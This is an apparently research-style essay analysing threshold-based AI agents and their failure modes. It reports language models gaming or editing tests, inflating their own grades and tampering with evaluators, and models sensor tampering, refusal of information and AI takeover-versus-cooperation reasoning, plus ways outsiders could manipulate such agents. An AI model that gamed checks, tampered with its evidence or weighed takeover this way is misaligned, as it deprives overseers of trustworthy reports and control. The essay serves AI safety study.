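The same method works on an agent with a success threshold of 0.95, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.76 to having made ten paperclips already, and an informant wants it to stop. The informant's best strategy is an inspection that leaves the estimate at either 0.95 or 0. If x is the probability of ending at 0.95, the average requires 0.95x = 0.76, so

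x = 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8

An inspection that passes every complete batch and one-sixth of the incomplete ones achieves this.

Now suppose the agent's estimate is 0.96 and the informant wants to provoke it. The inspection should leave the estimate either just below 0.95 or at 1. If it could end at exactly 0.95, the average would require 0.95x + (1 − x) = 0.96, so

x = (1 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.8

Because 0.95 still counts as enough, the informant can get as close to 0.8 as they like but not reach it. The inspection has to confirm slightly more than 21% of complete batches beyond doubt and return "inconclusive" for everything else. An inconclusive result lowers the success estimate only slightly, but enough to make the agent change its behaviour.

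If an agent's success estimate q is below its threshold t, the informant can satisfy it with probability q/t. If q is at or above t, the informant can provoke the agent with probability close to (1 − q)/(1 − t). With a threshold of 0.95, the risk of provocation is about 20% for an agent at 0.99 and about 98% for one at 0.951. An agent that has given up all its surplus success probability to reduce its impact is exactly at the threshold, so an honest informant can provoke it almost every time.

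Although both examples give 0.8, selected evidence is much more useful for provoking the agent than for falsely satisfying it. If the agent at 0.76 learned the truth, it would be satisfied 76% of the time, so the chosen inspection adds only four percentage points. When the batch passes, the goal is unmet in only 5% of cases, the failure rate the designer accepted.

If the agent at 0.96 learned the truth, it would have a reason to resume pursuit only 4% of the time. The inspection raises this to nearly 80%, and in almost 95% of those cases the goal has already been met. Compared with telling the agent the truth, the best inspection multiplies the chance of satisfying it by 1/t, or about 1.05, and the chance of provoking it by almost 1/(1 − t), or 20. If the designer raised the threshold to 0.99, the second factor would be almost 100.

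The informant can't raise this limit by arranging more honest inspections. Over the whole series, the agent's possible beliefs must still average to its starting belief, so an agent that starts at 0.96 has at most an 80% chance of ever falling below 0.95.

These results assume that the informant commits to an inspection in advance and reports the result truthfully. This is realistic where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers must register a clinical trial before it starts. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the informant gains nothing from being allowed to withhold results, as long as the agent knows which inspection took place and can verify what the informant reports. An informant who can't commit at all never does better than one who can.

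*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers commitments that are only partly credible. In one example, a central bank's report is genuine with some probability, and otherwise a political leader decides what it says. Distrust of such reports protects the agent much better from false reassurance than from false alarm. To satisfy the agent when its estimate is 0.76, a report must be genuine at least five-sixths of the time, because the agent can accept a pass only if at most one-sixth of incomplete batches pass, and a rigged report passes all of them. To provoke the agent when its estimate is 0.96, the report needs to be genuine only a little more than 21% of the time, which is enough to confirm the required share of complete batches. In both cases the outsider's chance of success stays at about 0.8.

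The other main assumption is that the agent understands how the informant produced the evidence and updates correctly. Kamenica (2019), a review of the field, includes this in the definition of Bayesian persuasion. It may be the less realistic of the two assumptions, because language-model agents are bad at predicting their own success.

An agent that ignores how its evidence was selected is much easier to provoke. Suppose an informant has records of 400 trials of the quiet plan, with 384 successes and 16 failures. If the informant leaves out 81 of the successes, the agent sees 319 genuine records with a success rate just under 95%. An agent that treats these records as a random sample becomes aggressive every time.

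### Planted doubt

An outsider can also undermine the agent's trust in all its evidence at once. Suppose the agent considers it possible that someone has tampered with its sensors so that they always show ten paperclips, and that it has really made fewer. Let d be the probability it gives to this. When the sensors show ten paperclips, the probability of tampering becomes

d / P(sensors show ten)

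which can't be less than d, because tampered sensors are certain to show ten. Reassuring readings therefore never reduce the doubt. If d is more than 0.05, no amount of such evidence can bring the success estimate up to 0.95.

For example, let d, the probability of tampering, be 0.06. Suppose that if there has been no tampering, the agent can count paperclips accurately and has a 0.96 chance of having made ten. Before counting, its estimate of success is 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.902. After a count that shows ten, the estimate rises to 0.902 / (0.902 + 0.06), or about 0.938. Counting again doesn't change it, since tampered sensors would give the same result every time.

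A smaller doubt has only a temporary effect. If d is 0.02, the estimate starts at 0.941, which is below the threshold, but one count raises it to 0.979. If d is 0.06, however, an agent that follows the mode-switching rule keeps maximising its chance of success until it finds evidence that the tampering could not have faked, such as a count by someone it has independent reason to trust.

The averaging rule also limits how often an honest informant can create such a doubt. If the agent starts with d at 0.01, true evidence will raise it above 0.05 less than 20% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to a liar, who might only need to fake one reading and let the agent discover the fraud.

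### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

The most direct way to raise an agent's success estimate is to meet its goal. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers do this when it takes few resources. An AI may develop preferences that nobody intended, such as wanting a high score from whatever grades its work. Giving it the score takes almost no resources, but if developers withhold it, the AI may try to get it by deceiving them or escaping their control. The post recommends that developers satisfy such preferences as long as they don't catch the AI working against them.

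To set the payment, developers would offer the AI real choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, such as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent. If the AI has only cheap preferences, it should then prefer cooperating to attempting a takeover as long as

P(takeover succeeds) < 0.99 × P(developers pay)

where both probabilities are the AI's own estimates. If it is 96% sure that the developers will pay, it would need a takeover to have about a 95% chance of success. If it is only 50% sure, a chance of just under 50% is enough.

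This condition describes an AI that maximises expected utility, so its willingness to cooperate falls gradually as its trust declines. Suppose instead that an agent has the capped goal of receiving the payment, with cooperation as its quiet plan and takeover as its aggressive one. If it is 96% sure that cooperating will get it paid, it cooperates even if it thinks a takeover is certain to work, because cooperation meets the 0.95 threshold with less impact. If it is only 94% sure, it attempts a takeover whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 94%. The threshold makes the agent safer than the expected-utility maximiser while it trusts its developers to pay, but nearly all of this extra safety disappears once that trust falls below 95%.

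Trust isn't enough if the AI also has preferences that take a lot of resources to satisfy. Redwood Research describes an AI whose motives are 90% preferences that take few resources to satisfy and 10% a desire for long-term power. Satisfying the 90% could leave it acting almost entirely on the desire for power, though it would still lose what developers were giving it if they caught it.

Developers also have to find out what the AI wants, which Redwood Research considers probably the biggest current obstacle. In a trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having such preferences. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it refused to choose. Two attempts show very little. An AI might also hide its preferences because it expects disapproval or doubts that it will be paid, so Redwood advises developers to keep their promises even during experiments.

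A record of kept promises may not convince an AI that it will be paid, because developers have so much influence over what it believes. The AI could suspect that they invented the record and don't intend to pay. If it gives this more than a 5% probability, the record can't raise its estimate to 95%, since an invented record would look the same as a real one. An outsider who wanted the AI to turn against its developers could encourage this suspicion, or just present true evidence of promises they had broken. If the AI was 96% sure of its payment and saw an aggressive plan that was more certain to succeed, its trust would only have to fall by slightly more than one percentage point for it to switch to that plan.

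## Agents that manipulate or protect their own success estimate

An agent can also influence its own success estimate. It might tape a photograph of ten paperclips over its camera, or refuse to look at a count that could lower the estimate. Whether it has a reason to do so depends partly on how it scores its plans. It could score a plan by how likely the plan is to produce ten paperclips, or by how likely its instruments are to show ten at the end.

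### Present beliefs or a later report

Add the photograph to the running example as a third plan, with figures chosen for illustration.

| Plan | Chance of ten real paperclips | Chance that the camera will show ten | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Quiet | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Aggressive | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

An agent that scores plans by its current beliefs about the paperclips gives the photograph plan a zero, because it knows that fooling the camera makes no paperclips. It picks the quiet plan. An agent that scores plans by the camera's later reading finds that all three reach the threshold of 0.95, so it picks the photograph, which has the least impact. The second aim, minimising impact, is meant for safety, but here it favours tampering because fooling one camera disturbs the world less than almost any real work.

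Tampering helps the agent only if its later estimate doesn't account for the tampering. If the agent remembers the photograph and allows for it, that estimate will be close to zero, however convincing the photograph is.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations a delusion box. They ask which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use one. Their goal-seeking agent is the closest to an agent with a capped goal, because it can score its goal only once and gains nothing afterwards. But its goal is defined on its observations alone, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. It starts using the box no later than when

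P(box exists) > 2^(f − r)

where f is the number of observations it would have to fake and r is the number of actions it would need to reach the goal honestly. If faking takes 3 steps and honest work takes 10, a probability of 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%, is enough. Capping the goal therefore doesn't keep this agent honest.

The goal-seeking agent also loses sight of the outside world, because it has to replace its observations, whereas a reward-seeking agent can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact. An agent that wants correct predictions gives itself observations that are easy to predict. Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, leaves the box mostly alone, because it can't learn about the outside world from faked observations.

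Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has learned enough to believe in the box, that nothing outside can read or change the box's program, and, at first, that nothing can damage the agent. When they drop the last assumption and let the environment rewrite the agent's code, the reward-seeker behaves, in a simple case, like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeker might look for somewhere safe and then use the box, or it might pursue its goal honestly.

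A threshold weakens the motive to tamper in one respect. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that if tampering always yields the maximum reward of 1 and honest work yields at most r, with r below 1, an agent that maximises reward always tampers, because it gains at least 1 − r each time. If an agent needs only 0.95 and honest work already offers 0.96, tampering does not help with its first aim, which is to reach the threshold. Both plans meet that aim, so the agent chooses between them by their impact. A designer could then make the agent favour honest work by giving interference with sensors a heavy weight in the impact measure. This would be impossible if tampering did better on the first aim.

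Oversight can also change which plan the agent chooses. Suppose operators find and remove the photograph with probability d, after which the camera shows no paperclips. The photograph plan's score falls to 0.999 × (1 − d), which is below 0.95 once d exceeds about 0.049. A 5% chance of discovery is enough to disqualify the plan, and the agent goes back to making paperclips if an honest plan qualifies. If none does, the agent looks for the surest way to get the right reading, which could mean taping up the photograph and keeping the operators away from it.

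*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the prospect of tampering later would give a reward maximiser reason to preserve itself and deceive people now. Once it controlled its reward, it would want to stop anyone from switching it off, and might disempower humanity to make sure. This argument relies largely on the agent valuing more reward, for longer, with more certainty. An agent that needs one reading of ten paperclips with probability 0.95 has much less reason to do any of this. If it needs the reading to stay at ten indefinitely, the argument applies again, because even a small yearly risk of discovery eventually adds up to more than 5%.

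### Removing the motive to tamper

A designer who wants the agent to judge plans by its beliefs about the world has to build that in. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works out what this requires. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, which is the program that turns information into a score, from tampering with the program's input. The photograph is an example of input tampering. In the paper's example, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and can stick little pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

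A diagram can represent each agent design, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the agent has a motive, because the influence might make no difference to the reward.

To stop an agent from tampering with its reward function, Everitt and colleagues have it evaluate future outcomes by its current function. The agent then gains nothing directly by rewriting the function, because it still uses the current version to evaluate the result. But its later actions will depend on whatever function it has then, so an agent that plans for this may want to protect its current function from everyone, including its designers. An agent that plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions has no such motive.

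These conclusions depend on assumptions about the reward function:

- It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, the agent may want to change it to impress them.
- It assigns rewards to states of the world, and not to future versions of itself.
- Its changes carry no information about what will happen next. (Only the agent that plans for changes to its reward function needs this assumption.)

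Everitt and colleagues address false inputs by adopting Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that tapes up a photograph still believes there are no paperclips, so it gets no reward. However, the agent might alter the model that produces its beliefs. It has no motive to do this if it judges the future by its present model, plans as though it would keep using that model, and has a fixed reward function and a private model. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes show whether it is making progress.

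Privacy may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. If operators watch the success estimate on a screen and shut the agent down when the estimate looks wrong, it affects the world directly, and the agent has a reason to control what they see. According to *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, this kind of design also needs an accurate model of the world, but an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

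A design that looks good on paper may also fail in training. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents earned one reward for the task and another, capped at 0.75 per episode, for relieving artificial "needs". When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs at once, agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

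The reward did not favour this outcome. On all 200 sampled layouts, some way of solving the task earned more than 0.75, and the best policies used the reset once or twice and then solved the task. In a simplified version of the grid, using the reset earned only 0.012 or 0.048 more than the best route without it, depending on how fast the needs grew. The learning algorithm failed to find the better policy, and its behaviour stayed close to random.

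With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset, the agent went back to completing the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 it succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. Impact could act as a similar penalty, but Metoyer subtracted the penalty from the task reward, so it counted from the start. An agent with a threshold considers impact only when choosing between plans that already look good enough.

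### When the agent would rather not know

Everitt and colleagues use a rule that holds for agents that maximise expected reward. If an observation affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative. An agent with a threshold can have a reason to make it less informative, even if the agent cares only about real paperclips and judges every plan by its present beliefs. Its later actions will depend on its later estimate of success, and it may now disapprove of those actions.

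Suppose the agent is following its quiet plan, with an estimated success probability of 0.96, and is offered a free test. The test is equally likely to move the estimate to 0.975 or 0.945, which average to 0.96, as unbiased evidence requires. It reveals nothing about the aggressive plan. The agent keeps the quiet plan if the estimate rises and switches to the aggressive one if it falls. The agent is also offered a second test, which would show with certainty whether the quiet plan will work.

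| Choice | Chance of success, judged beforehand | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.96 | 1 |
| Test that leaves 0.975 or 0.945 | 0.987 | 500.5 |
| Test that settles the matter | 0.99996 | 40.96 |

All three choices reach the threshold, so the agent compares their impact and declines both tests. It would accept up to 499.5 units of extra impact to avoid the partial test, and almost 40 to avoid the conclusive one. If an auditor brought the partial test, the agent would therefore be willing to do serious damage to avoid learning the results.

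From the designer's point of view, declining the test is defensible, because the agent already has the required chance of success and the extra success would have serious drawbacks. The danger is how far the agent would go to avoid seeing the result. It would have no reason to avoid the result if it could see it and keep to the quiet plan regardless, or if it failed to foresee its own reaction.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that this aversion to information is a general problem for anyone who violates independence, as an agent with a threshold does. Here, the agent stays quiet if the news is good, but if it learns that the news is bad, it prefers the aggressive plan. Before learning the news, it prefers staying quiet in both cases to staying quiet only if the news is good. It therefore prefers not to learn the news before choosing.

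Wakker assumes that the information is free and changes only the probabilities, and that the person cannot commit to a later choice in advance. He admits that his defence of these assumptions may look circular, and that readers may take the argument more as a proposal about what decision theory should require than as a proof. Using the argument to predict the behaviour of a machine that applies its rule afresh to each new estimate doesn't require settling what is rational.

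Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, give an example of someone who pays to stay ignorant. Lin owns a ticket to a game that pays $2 if a coin lands heads on the first toss, $4 if the first heads comes on the second toss, $8 on the third, and so on. Before she knows the result, she values the ticket above any finite sum. A stranger is coming to tell her what it won and then offer her a fresh ticket in exchange for hers and $100. Her winnings are sure to be finite, so she knows she will accept once she learns them. She now considers that a bad trade, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have met the stranger and kept her ticket for nothing. Russell and Isaacs regard simply resolving to keep the ticket as "giving up", because Lin's theory would then guide only one very special decision.

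The ability to ignore a result also matters in other theories. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents that can't settle on exact probabilities and judge options by the lowest expected value their beliefs allow. Free information can make such an agent worse off if the agent has to act on what it learns, but never if the agent can ignore it.

Even conclusive information has a negative value in the table, although *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* proves, in reply to Wakker, that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom. An agent with a threshold violates dominance in its usual form, which requires an agent to prefer an option that turns out at least as well in every case and better in some. If we treat the aggressive plan as certain to work, for simplicity, an agent that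 takes the conclusive test gets the same result as one that skips it in 96% of cases. In the other 4%, it gets success with an impact of 1,000 instead of failure with an impact of 1, which it also prefers. Yet beforehand it prefers to skip the test, because it is willing to fail 4% of the time.

Operations researchers met the same difficulty in chance-constrained programming, where a planner looks for the lowest-cost plan that meets its requirements with a set probability. This is the first clause of the plan-selection rule, with cost in place of impact. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which free information has a negative value and perfect information is worst of all. In the table above, by contrast, the partial test is worse than perfect information because it so often leaves the estimate just below the threshold. Jagannathan later tried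 to remove Blau's anomaly by giving the planner a utility function, but *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* objected that this produces a different problem and so doesn't refute Blau.

An agent below the threshold, by contrast, has a reason to seek tests. Suppose it estimates that the quiet plan has a 0.94 chance of success. Without a test, it takes the aggressive plan, which has an impact of 1,000. A conclusive test would let it use the quiet plan 94% of the time, reducing the average impact to about 61. A weaker test would reduce it further. If the test detects only about 18% of the cases in which the quiet plan would fail, and gives no warning otherwise, the absence of a warning raises the estimate to the threshold of 0.95. The average impact is then about 11.5, and the overall chance of success is still just above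 0.95.

So an agent that chooses its own tests will test plans that seem slightly too weak, prefer tests that miss most faults, and leave alone any plan that already seems good enough. These choices follow from its aims if its estimates are correct. If the estimates are too optimistic, the same choices keep the agent from discovering the error.

Participants in forum discussions of satisficers argue that if a satisficer must also never let its expected utility fall below the target in future, it will blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it is satisfied, so that no new information can lower its expected utility. The plan-selection rule contains no such requirement, but an agent with foresight has a similar motive to blind itself, since it then can't receive information that would make it aggressive. Switching itself off would lower the chance of success unless the paperclips are already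 made or the rest of the plan can run unattended.

A switched-off agent is presumably safe, but one that keeps working without new observations is less safe, because it can't notice that its plan has gone wrong or receive its operators' instruction to stop.

### How much checking is enough

Other agents check too much. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom objects that an agent with a capped output can never quite rule out having failed. In his extreme case, an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might eventually turn all available matter into computers and sensors, in case it had miscounted or its memories were false. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, describes the same failure with only ten paperclips. It suggests that using so many resources would be less worthwhile for an agent with a short time horizon or a goal that takes few resources to fulfil.

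If an agent cares about real paperclips, checking is useful only while it can still fix any problem it finds, for example by replacing a missing paperclip. Writers who addressed this "over-verification problem" in 2026 proposed limiting the goal in time as well as in amount. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow had argued that an AI sent to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for vast resources, because collecting them would delay the milk. The reply was that the AI could deliver the milk first and then convert the planet into computers to confirm the delivery. If the milk has to arrive within ten minutes, nothing the AI does after that can change whether it succeeded.

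The same discussion extends the point to repeated goals, such as making a fixed number of paperclips each year. An AI that seized the world's resources to recount its paperclips might provoke people to fight back, which would threaten next year's quota more than a miscount would threaten this year's. This reasoning is weaker for an AI confident of winning. A yearly quota also gives an AI a lasting reason to keep operating.

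A deadline seems to suit short tasks, although it doesn't restrain the agent before it passes. It also fails if the agent scores plans by a later report, because the agent can still improve that report after the deadline, by honest checking or by fraud. The mode-switching rule needs a small addition to handle ties. If the deadline passes with the estimate at 0.94, no action can change the chance of success, so all actions tie, and the designer has to specify that the agent then takes the one with the least impact.

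A threshold ends the checking without a deadline. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. The odds are 9 to 1, and a probability of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The agent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of

19 / 9 ≈ 2.1

meaning a result that is about 2.1 times as likely if the paperclips are all there as if they are not. An inspection that passes every complete batch and 47% of incomplete ones is good enough. Most real inspections are better than that. Bostrom's AI would carry on. Sixteen independent passes of this inspection would bring the chance of error below one in a million, and it would still have a reason for a seventeenth.

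If the batch fails, the agent knows that it is incomplete and can make up the shortfall. Judged beforehand, the plan to inspect once and repair if necessary succeeds with probability

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.53 × (chance that the repair works)

which reaches 0.95 if the repair works at least 95% of the time. An agent following the plan-selection rule can therefore choose this modest inspection. An agent following the mode-switching rule would probably choose the most exhaustive inspection it could arrange. The threshold tells that agent when to stop checking, but places no limit on how it checks until then.

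The passes also have to be independent, and they aren't if somebody has planted a doubt about the sensors they all rely on.

### Language models that alter their own tests

Recent experiments show that language models sometimes improve a score without improving the work. The clearest comparison is by Africa and Ting, who trained two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

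When the grade the Llama model gave its own work was also its reward, its reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 for summaries, compared with 0.20 for judging whether film reviews were positive. Separating the grade from the reward reduced the excess for summaries to about 0.55, which is still large. The other model, Mistral, kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades.

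Larger commercial agents have changed or evaded their tests too. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in a setting where the agents could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code openly gamed the tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that come across weaknesses in the scoring while working normally on a task, when their instructions don't mention evaluation or oversight. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) found that agents working on machine-learning projects often tried to tamper with the evaluator, and that locking the evaluator eliminated these attempts.

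It is harder to establish how often this happens in ordinary use. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current measurement methods underdeveloped, because they often rely on another language model to read an agent's reasoning afterwards and judge its intentions.

These agents weren't known to use a success threshold either, and an agent that fakes a test result may still believe that its code doesn't work. The experiments are relevant to agents with a threshold only if a designer computes the success estimate from a score that the agent can alter. For a coding agent, the share of tests passed would be an obvious choice. Deleting one failing test could then raise the estimate above 0.95, with far less impact than repairing the program.

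## Replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual trade-off

While its success estimate is below the threshold, an agent with a capped goal accepts any amount of impact for a slightly better chance of success. *Multiobjective MDPs with conditional lexicographic reward preferences* (2015) criticises strict lexicographic orders for similar rigidity, because they rule out accepting even a minimal risk in return for a large saving. A designer can avoid this by penalising impact and letting the value of success rise gradually with the estimate.

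### The smoothed score

One way to do this is to have the agent choose the plan with the highest score, where

score(a) = σ( (q(a) − t) / w ) − λ I(a)

and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

As before, q is the success estimate, t the threshold and I the impact. The width w sets how gradually the success term rises around the threshold, and the weight λ is the price of one unit of impact. With a threshold of 0.95 and a width of 0.02, the success term is 0.08 at an estimate of 0.90, 0.50 at 0.95, 0.62 at 0.96 and 0.92 at certainty. (All the calculations with this score are illustrations.)

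Narrowing the width turns the curve into a step, but the agent still doesn't follow the plan-selection rule. If the width is narrow and no plan reaches the threshold, every success term is close to zero, so the agent gives up and picks the plan with the least impact. In the same situation, the original agent would pick the plan most likely to succeed and turn aggressive.

A simpler alternative is a score that is linear in probability, q − λI. A commenter on *Learning Impact in RL*, a forum post about training an agent to separate its own effects from what would have happened anyway, points out that an earlier low-impact proposal has the same form, utility minus a weighted penalty. The linear score is an ordinary expected utility, so it satisfies continuity and independence. But it no longer treats any probability of success as enough, because raising q from 0.98 to 0.99 is worth as much as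 raising it from 0.50 to 0.51.

A linear score also makes some plans unreachable. Ding and colleagues note that it can't find deterministic policies in concave regions of the trade-off between objectives. Suppose the running example has a third plan with a success probability of 0.97 and an impact of 400. A linear agent prefers it to the quiet plan only if λ is below 0.000025, and to the aggressive plan only if λ is above 0.000048. No λ meets both conditions, so the agent never chooses the third plan. As λ falls past 0.000039, the agent switches directly from the quiet plan to the aggressive one. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, warns of this effect, in which small changes in preferences cause huge changes in policy. A logistic score with a width of 0.01 does select the third plan, for any λ between about 0.0002 and 0.00037.

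### What smoothing repairs

The logistic score restores continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, the score of a gamble between A and C changes smoothly as A becomes more likely, so at some probability the gamble has the same score as B. The agent no longer sacrifices as much to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk as to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk.

The score also limits how much impact the agent will accept. Doing nothing scores almost zero, and the success term can't exceed 0.92 at a width of 0.02. With λ at 0.0005, any plan with an impact above about 1,850 scores worse than doing nothing, so the agent never chooses it.

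Estimation errors have a limited effect too, at least by the agent's own score. The logistic curve is steepest at the threshold, where its slope is 1/(4w), so an error of at most e changes any plan's score by at most e/(4w). In the worst case, the agent underrates the best plan by that amount and overrates the plan it chooses by the same amount. Its loss is then at most

e/(4w) + e/(4w) = e/(2w)

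With a width of 0.02, the agent loses at most 0.05 from errors of up to 0.002, or at most 0.025 if it misjudges only one plan.

The difference is clearest in the continuous range of plans, where a plan with success probability p has an impact of 1/(1 − p). The following table compares the two agents when every success estimate is too low by the same amount. The smoothed agent has a width of 0.02 and a λ of 0.0005.

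| How much too low every estimate is | Impact with a sharp threshold | Impact with the smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 102 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 157 |
| 0.05 | no limit | 156 |
| 0.08 | no limit | 103 |
| 0.11 | no limit | 1 |

As its estimates become more pessimistic, the smoothed agent at first tries harder and then eases off. When the error is slightly more than 0.10, it abruptly switches to the plan with the least impact, which has no chance of success, and its impact drops from about 48 to 1. Armstrong's informal satisficer would also rather fail than disrupt the world. However, the smoothed agent is useless for difficult tasks. If its best plan has a success probability of 0.80, the success term is only about 0.0006, so the agent will accept little more than one unit of impact to carry it out.

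### What still jumps

An agent with only a few separate plans has to switch from one to another at some point. In the running example, with a width of 0.02 and the aggressive plan's estimate fixed at 0.999, where it switches depends on how heavily impact is penalized.

| Weight λ | Quiet plan's estimate below which the agent turns aggressive |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.969 |
| 0.0003 | 0.960 |
| 0.0005 | 0.944 |
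| 0.0007 | 0.925 |
| 0.0009 | 0.874 |
| 0.001 | never |

At the point of change, impact still jumps from 1 to 1,000. The penalty per unit of impact, λ, matters more here than the smoothing. With λ at 0.0002, the agent chooses the aggressive plan even when all its estimates are correct. At 0.0003, the quiet plan's true success probability of 0.96 is almost exactly at the point of change, so a smaller error in the estimate can change the agent's choice than with a sharp threshold. At 0.001, the penalty for the aggressive plan's impact is greater than the value of any possible success.

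The error bound allows these jumps because it measures loss in the agent's own score, where extra success offsets extra impact. With λ at 0.0005, the agent switches to the aggressive plan if it underestimates the quiet plan by slightly more than 0.016. It then loses about 0.20 by its own score, just inside the e/(4w) limit for an error about one plan. That loss is equivalent to roughly 400 units of impact, but impact actually rises by 999. If the designer set λ too low, the bound makes the agent look safer than it is.

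Smoothing also does not restore independence, because the success term is still curved. The earlier example had a 2% risk of a power cut that would ruin either plan. With λ at 0.0004, the agent chooses the quiet plan without this risk and the aggressive plan with it. With λ at 0.0005, no shared risk of any size makes it switch to the aggressive plan. A higher λ can therefore remove this reversal for a given pair of plans, but the designer would have to know the plans in advance.

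### The limits on width

A wider curve reduces the effect of errors but makes it less clear how much success is enough. The interval from the threshold to certainty is only 0.05 long, and the success term must make most of its rise there for the agent to treat the goal as met.

| Width | Success term at 0.90 | At 0.95 | At certainty | Limit on the loss from errors of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
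| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

At a width of 0.1, the success term is 0.62 even when success is certain, well short of 1. The curve is also nearly straight between 0.90 and 1, so the agent behaves much like one with a linear score. Rescaling the term so that certainty scores 1 doesn't help, because the curve stays nearly straight. A plan with a 90% chance of success would score 0.61 and a plan at the threshold 0.80. Rescaling would also raise the limit on the loss by the same factor as the success term.

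Smoothing the threshold can't remove the effect of errors as large as the gap between the threshold and certainty. If errors reach 0.05, the limit on the loss at a width of 0.02 is 1.25, which is more than the whole range of the success term. With other curves too, at least half of any rise between 0.95 and 1 must occur in one half of that interval, so an error of 0.025 can change the success term by at least half of the rise.

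The designer can make more room by lowering the curve's midpoint. With the midpoint at 0.85 and a width of 0.06, a plan that is certain to succeed still scores 0.92, and the limit on the loss falls to a third. But a plan with a 90% chance of success would score 0.70, so the agent would often settle for less than the designer originally wanted.

The measured errors of language-model agents are well outside this range. Even the better-calibrated models overestimated their success by about 13 percentage points on some tasks. For errors of that size, reducing the limit on the loss to 0.25 would require a width of 0.26. The success term would then be 0.50 at the threshold and 0.55 when the agent is certain of success.

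### Paying for more certainty

Unlike an agent with a sharp threshold, a smoothed agent still gains from raising its success probability beyond 0.95. With a smoothing width of 0.02, going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the success term by about 0.063. If λ is 0.0005, the agent will accept up to 126 units of impact for that gain.

This is why, even with accurate estimates, the smoothed agent chose a plan in the continuous range with a success probability of 0.99 and an impact of 102, compared with an impact of 20 for the agent with a sharp threshold. Increasing λ, the weight on impact, moves its choice back towards the threshold and reduces the impact to 58 when λ is 0.002, 32 when it is 0.01 and 24 when it is 0.02. But when λ rises slightly above 0.026, the agent abandons the goal, and its impact drops from about 22 to 1. No value of λ makes it choose the plan with a success probability of exactly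 0.95 and an impact of 20.

Unlike the original agent, this agent keeps a safety margin. It stays well above 0.95 because it values extra certainty, but keeping the margin means having more impact. Whether the margin justifies the added impact depends on how large the estimation errors are. If the estimates are accurate, the margin is unnecessary, but a shared error of 0.05 is enough to make the sharp threshold far more dangerous.

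### Manipulating a smoothed agent

The harm from false evidence, measured by the agent's own score, is at most proportional to how far the evidence moves the estimates. A manipulator who can shift every estimate by 0.001 can lower the score of an agent with a width of 0.02 by at most 0.025. Doubling the shift doubles this limit.

But outsiders usually want something other than a lower score. A supplier who profits when the agent turns aggressive cares only about where the behaviour changes. To trigger the change in the original agent, the supplier has to lower the quiet plan's estimate from 0.96 to just under 0.95, a shift of 0.010. With λ at 0.0005, the estimate has to fall to just under 0.944, a shift of 0.016, which adds little protection. With λ at 0.0009, the required shift is 0.086.

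The same points of change determine what an honest informant can achieve by selecting true evidence. If the agent's estimate is 0.96, the informant can provoke it with probability close to

0.04 / (1 − point of change)

With λ at 0.0005 this is about 71%, compared with 80% for the sharp threshold. With λ at 0.0009 it is about 32%.

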